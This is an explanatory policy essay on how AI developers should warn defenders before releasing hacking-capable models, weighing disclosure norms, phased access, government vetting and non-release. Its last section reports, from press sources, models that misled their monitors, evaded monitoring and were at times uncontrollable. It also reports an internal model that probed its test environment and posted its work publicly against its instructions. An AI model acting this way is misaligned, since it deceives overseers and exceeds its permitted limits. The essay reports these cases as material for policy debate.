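Several proposals for pre-release warning borrow from coordinated disclosure, which settled a similar argument about how long to keep a software flaw private. Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the American cable company Comcast describe its history in an essay for Aspen Digital. Early researchers sometimes published flaws at once, software makers sometimes denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered from the confusion. A coordination centre opened at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, similar centres followed, and common standards eventually gave researchers and software makers predictable rules. Garg and his colleagues argue that these rules sped up fixes, and they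 want similar rules, called Responsible Advanced Access, for cyber-capable models.

Warning people about a new model differs from reporting a software flaw because a flaw is one mistake that a patch can fix, and no patch removes a model's general ability to hack. After the shop's programmer adds the missing check on invoices, an attacker can use the model to look for another flaw, or to try stolen passwords and exploit careless settings instead. A researcher who finds a flaw can also usually identify the maintainer to warn, while a new model can affect anyone who uses a computer.

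A researcher's deadline for publishing a flaw puts pressure on the maintainer, who can fix it, whereas a developer's launch date puts pressure on thousands of organisations that can't remove the danger and may not be able to prepare in time. The developer also decides when the danger from its model begins, at least until a competitor offers something similar, while the flaw existed before the researcher found it.

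The essay's main claim still holds despite these objections because it is about making the procedure public. A software maker can benefit from knowing how to apply for access and how long it will have, even if no patch can remove the underlying ability.

The wait before disclosing a flaw also ends naturally when the patch is released, and AI developers could set a similar end point. A company could choose a list of important programs, have defenders search them repeatedly with the new model, and release the model when the searches find few serious new flaws in the versions people are running. Some of the data that Uren wants governments to collect would help: how many zero-days each new model finds, how severe they are, whether the number is falling and whether software makers are patching them.

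This test would be better than an arbitrary number of days, but developers might never pass it. In the autumn, Claude was still adding candidate flaws to Anthropic's list far faster than maintainers could patch them. A developer that waited until its searches stopped finding new flaws would probably still be waiting when an open-weight model matched its own.

### Does a warning help attackers?

Attackers learn from an announcement that a model has broken into every major browser that the flaws exist, and they may learn from the accompanying research how to look for them. Carlini and colleagues described their simple harness in April. About four weeks later, according to Uren, the former Google engineer Niels Provos published a post showing that he had found some of Mythos' bugs independently. He used older commercial and open-weight models with a harness of his own. A criminal with the same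 skill could have done this and kept the results secret.

Attackers who already have zero-days also gain a reason to use them before defenders find the same flaws. A warning with a launch date might make them hurry even more.

How much a warning helps attackers depends on its contents. In its August notice, OpenAI disclosed only that a stronger model was coming, which attackers would have expected anyway, and gave no technique or target. The details of an unpatched flaw could help them a great deal. The risk of tipping off attackers is therefore a good reason to keep flaws private, but a weak reason to withhold a test rating or a launch date.

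Competitors can learn more from a rating, because it shows that a level of ability is achievable, and early notice gives them time to launch first. A company that feared this might say nothing until launch day. If developers instead agreed on release dates among themselves, they could violate competition law. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, which would help with this problem.

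### How long should a developer wait?

People who disagree about how much warning a developer owes are divided over whether attackers will soon have the hacking ability of models like Mythos whatever the developer does, and over which defenders can use more time. They mostly accept that these models are good at hacking.

#### Months of restricted access

Anthropic took this position in April. The best argument for it is that a few organisations can fix software for everyone. Mozilla reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox after getting access to Mythos Preview, and anyone who installed the updates was safer, even if they had never heard of Mythos.

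A slower release may also spread out the patching. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a "vulnerability patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over decades. Uren expects further waves with each new model. In the spring, CISA, the American cyber security agency, considered giving government agencies as little as three days, instead of the usual three weeks, to patch flaws under active attack. Organisations would struggle to meet such deadlines if everyone got a powerful new model on the same day.

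Uren thinks that holding models back for 90 days "probably won't achieve as much as we'd like", because experts such as Provos can already find many of the same flaws with older models. This is a strong objection to a delay meant to keep flaws hidden, but a weaker one to a delay meant to keep attackers from building exploits, because Mythos Preview built them far better than older models did. That advantage had largely disappeared in browser exploits by the end of August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. A developer can restrict its own model for longer, but the additional months protect fewer people.

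#### Early access for many more defenders

Garg and his colleagues at Comcast think developers should not be the only ones to decide who gets early access. No company knows all the software that runs telephone networks, power stations, factories and banks, so a private list will leave gaps. A company with early access can also gain an advantage over a competitor that was left out for no clear reason.

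The Comcast employees want public criteria for access, based on how much harm an organisation's failure would cause, and an open application process. Access would grow in phases, so that maintainers could begin fixing the first findings before more people started looking. Participants would have to handle the model securely and share what they learned, and would know the penalties for misuse in advance. Existing government and industry bodies would coordinate the work, without a new licensing system. The employees aren't neutral, because Comcast runs critical infrastructure and might qualify under such rules.

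According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, OpenAI holds a related view, which it calls "controlled acceleration". OpenAI argues that criminals will adopt whatever tools they can get, so the best protection is to equip trusted defenders faster.

However, each additional user adds an account that a criminal could steal, and unapproved people reportedly got into Mythos while the programme was still small. Phased access and strict handling rules reduce this risk but don't remove it. Many small organisations would also gain little from the model without someone to run it, and the Comcast paper acknowledges that finding flaws faster raises operators' costs at first. It suggests that governments could help pay, as some have for fixing ordinary vulnerabilities.

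The proposal is the most convincing answer to who should get access, but it does not specify how many days early access should last.

#### Government vetting first

A developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view in the industry that progress may need to slow, but "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". In this prisoner's dilemma, all the developers might prefer that everyone wait for defenders, yet each could profit by launching while the others wait.

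A government can change this by making every developer wait. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow development. A government can also warn sectors that a developer overlooks, and it has no product to sell. CEPA's Elly Rostoum noted that without such oversight, Anthropic was in effect "behaving like a regulator".

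The vetting framework the United States set up in 2026 does little to solve the dilemma. Participation is voluntary, so a careless company can launch while a careful one waits for the government's assessment. Officials have no deadline, so a developer can't tell defenders when a release will come. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and his agency is reportedly using Mythos. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it has some reason to want flaws left open.

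These problems are specific to the American framework. A law with published criteria, a fixed review period and a right of appeal would avoid most of them. In May, however, Uren advised the government to collect evidence before imposing strict rules, because policymakers did not yet understand how to respond. By December, officials had much more evidence, including the tests of GLM-5.3 and Astra.

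#### Little or no delay

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that restricting access mainly hurts defenders. It says attackers will get strong models elsewhere, while banks, hospitals and utilities without access can't use the best tools to search their own code. The institute adds that under restricted access "the little guy tends to lose", because companies and officials favour large, well-known organisations.

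It gives the example of a bank and an attacker with the same model. The bank has the advantage because it can search its own source code and fix the vulnerabilities it finds, while the attacker usually has to work from outside. If both will eventually have the model, the bank should get it as soon as possible.

The institute argues that attackers are already close. It cites the startup AISLE, which reported that all eight models it tried detected the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, including one that cost only $0.11 per million tokens. The institute also notes that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, scored 66.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview.

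Both comparisons understate how much capability a developer can withhold by restricting access to a model. AISLE gave the models the relevant code, and neither test required them to produce a working exploit, the task on which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of Opus 4.6.

The bank example also assumes that the bank wrote its own software and can repair it at least as fast as attackers can exploit it. A hospital or small shop has to wait for its suppliers to fix flaws, and open-source maintainers had fallen far behind on the ones Anthropic reported. For these organisations, giving everyone earlier access would lead to more attacks before more fixes arrived.

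The institute's argument is strongest once a comparable open-weight model is available. Attackers can then use that model without restrictions, so keeping a similar closed model from ordinary defenders protects almost nobody. If GLM-5.3 can already build a particular kind of exploit, a developer should need a good reason to deny a hospital's security staff a model that can do the same.

#### No release of the strongest models

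Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think no period of warning would be enough. On November 24, Axios reported that staff at both companies considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release safely. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says Axios drew on more than two dozen sources, who described tests in which models hid how they reached their answers or misled the people monitoring them. The sources also said the models had at times been impossible to control. One researcher said that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

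Some staff wanted the companies to stop training new models. Others feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and were "out of touch" with how serious the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

Their best argument is that a warning helps only if people know what they are preparing for. Defenders can prepare for criminals who use a model to look for flaws, but not in the same way for a model that attacks without instructions and hides what it is doing. Vetting customers also offers little protection from such a model.

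The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the models they described, so the details warrant caution. Some people have supported the concern on the record. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. They were talking about much more than hacking. OpenAI's own tests had also shown that Astra could evade monitoring much better than its predecessor when researchers told it to.

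Responding to the November report, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. In another case at OpenAI, an internal model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment. It then posted its work publicly on GitHub, although its instructions were to share it on the company's private messaging system, according to Τα Νέα's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026).

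Keeping a model inside the company therefore prevents customers from misusing it but does not remove the danger that most worries these employees. It also prevents defenders outside the company from using the model to search their software for vulnerabilities. Stopping training would address the danger more directly, but if only one company stopped, its competitors could still build a similar model.

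Business Today's *'Stop training new models': OpenAI and Anthropic employees raise alarm* describes a compromise under discussion, in which the two companies would offer their strongest models only through specific business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would limit what customers could ask the models to do, but the companies would still run them internally. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but as of late November neither company had announced whether it would keep its strongest models from the public.
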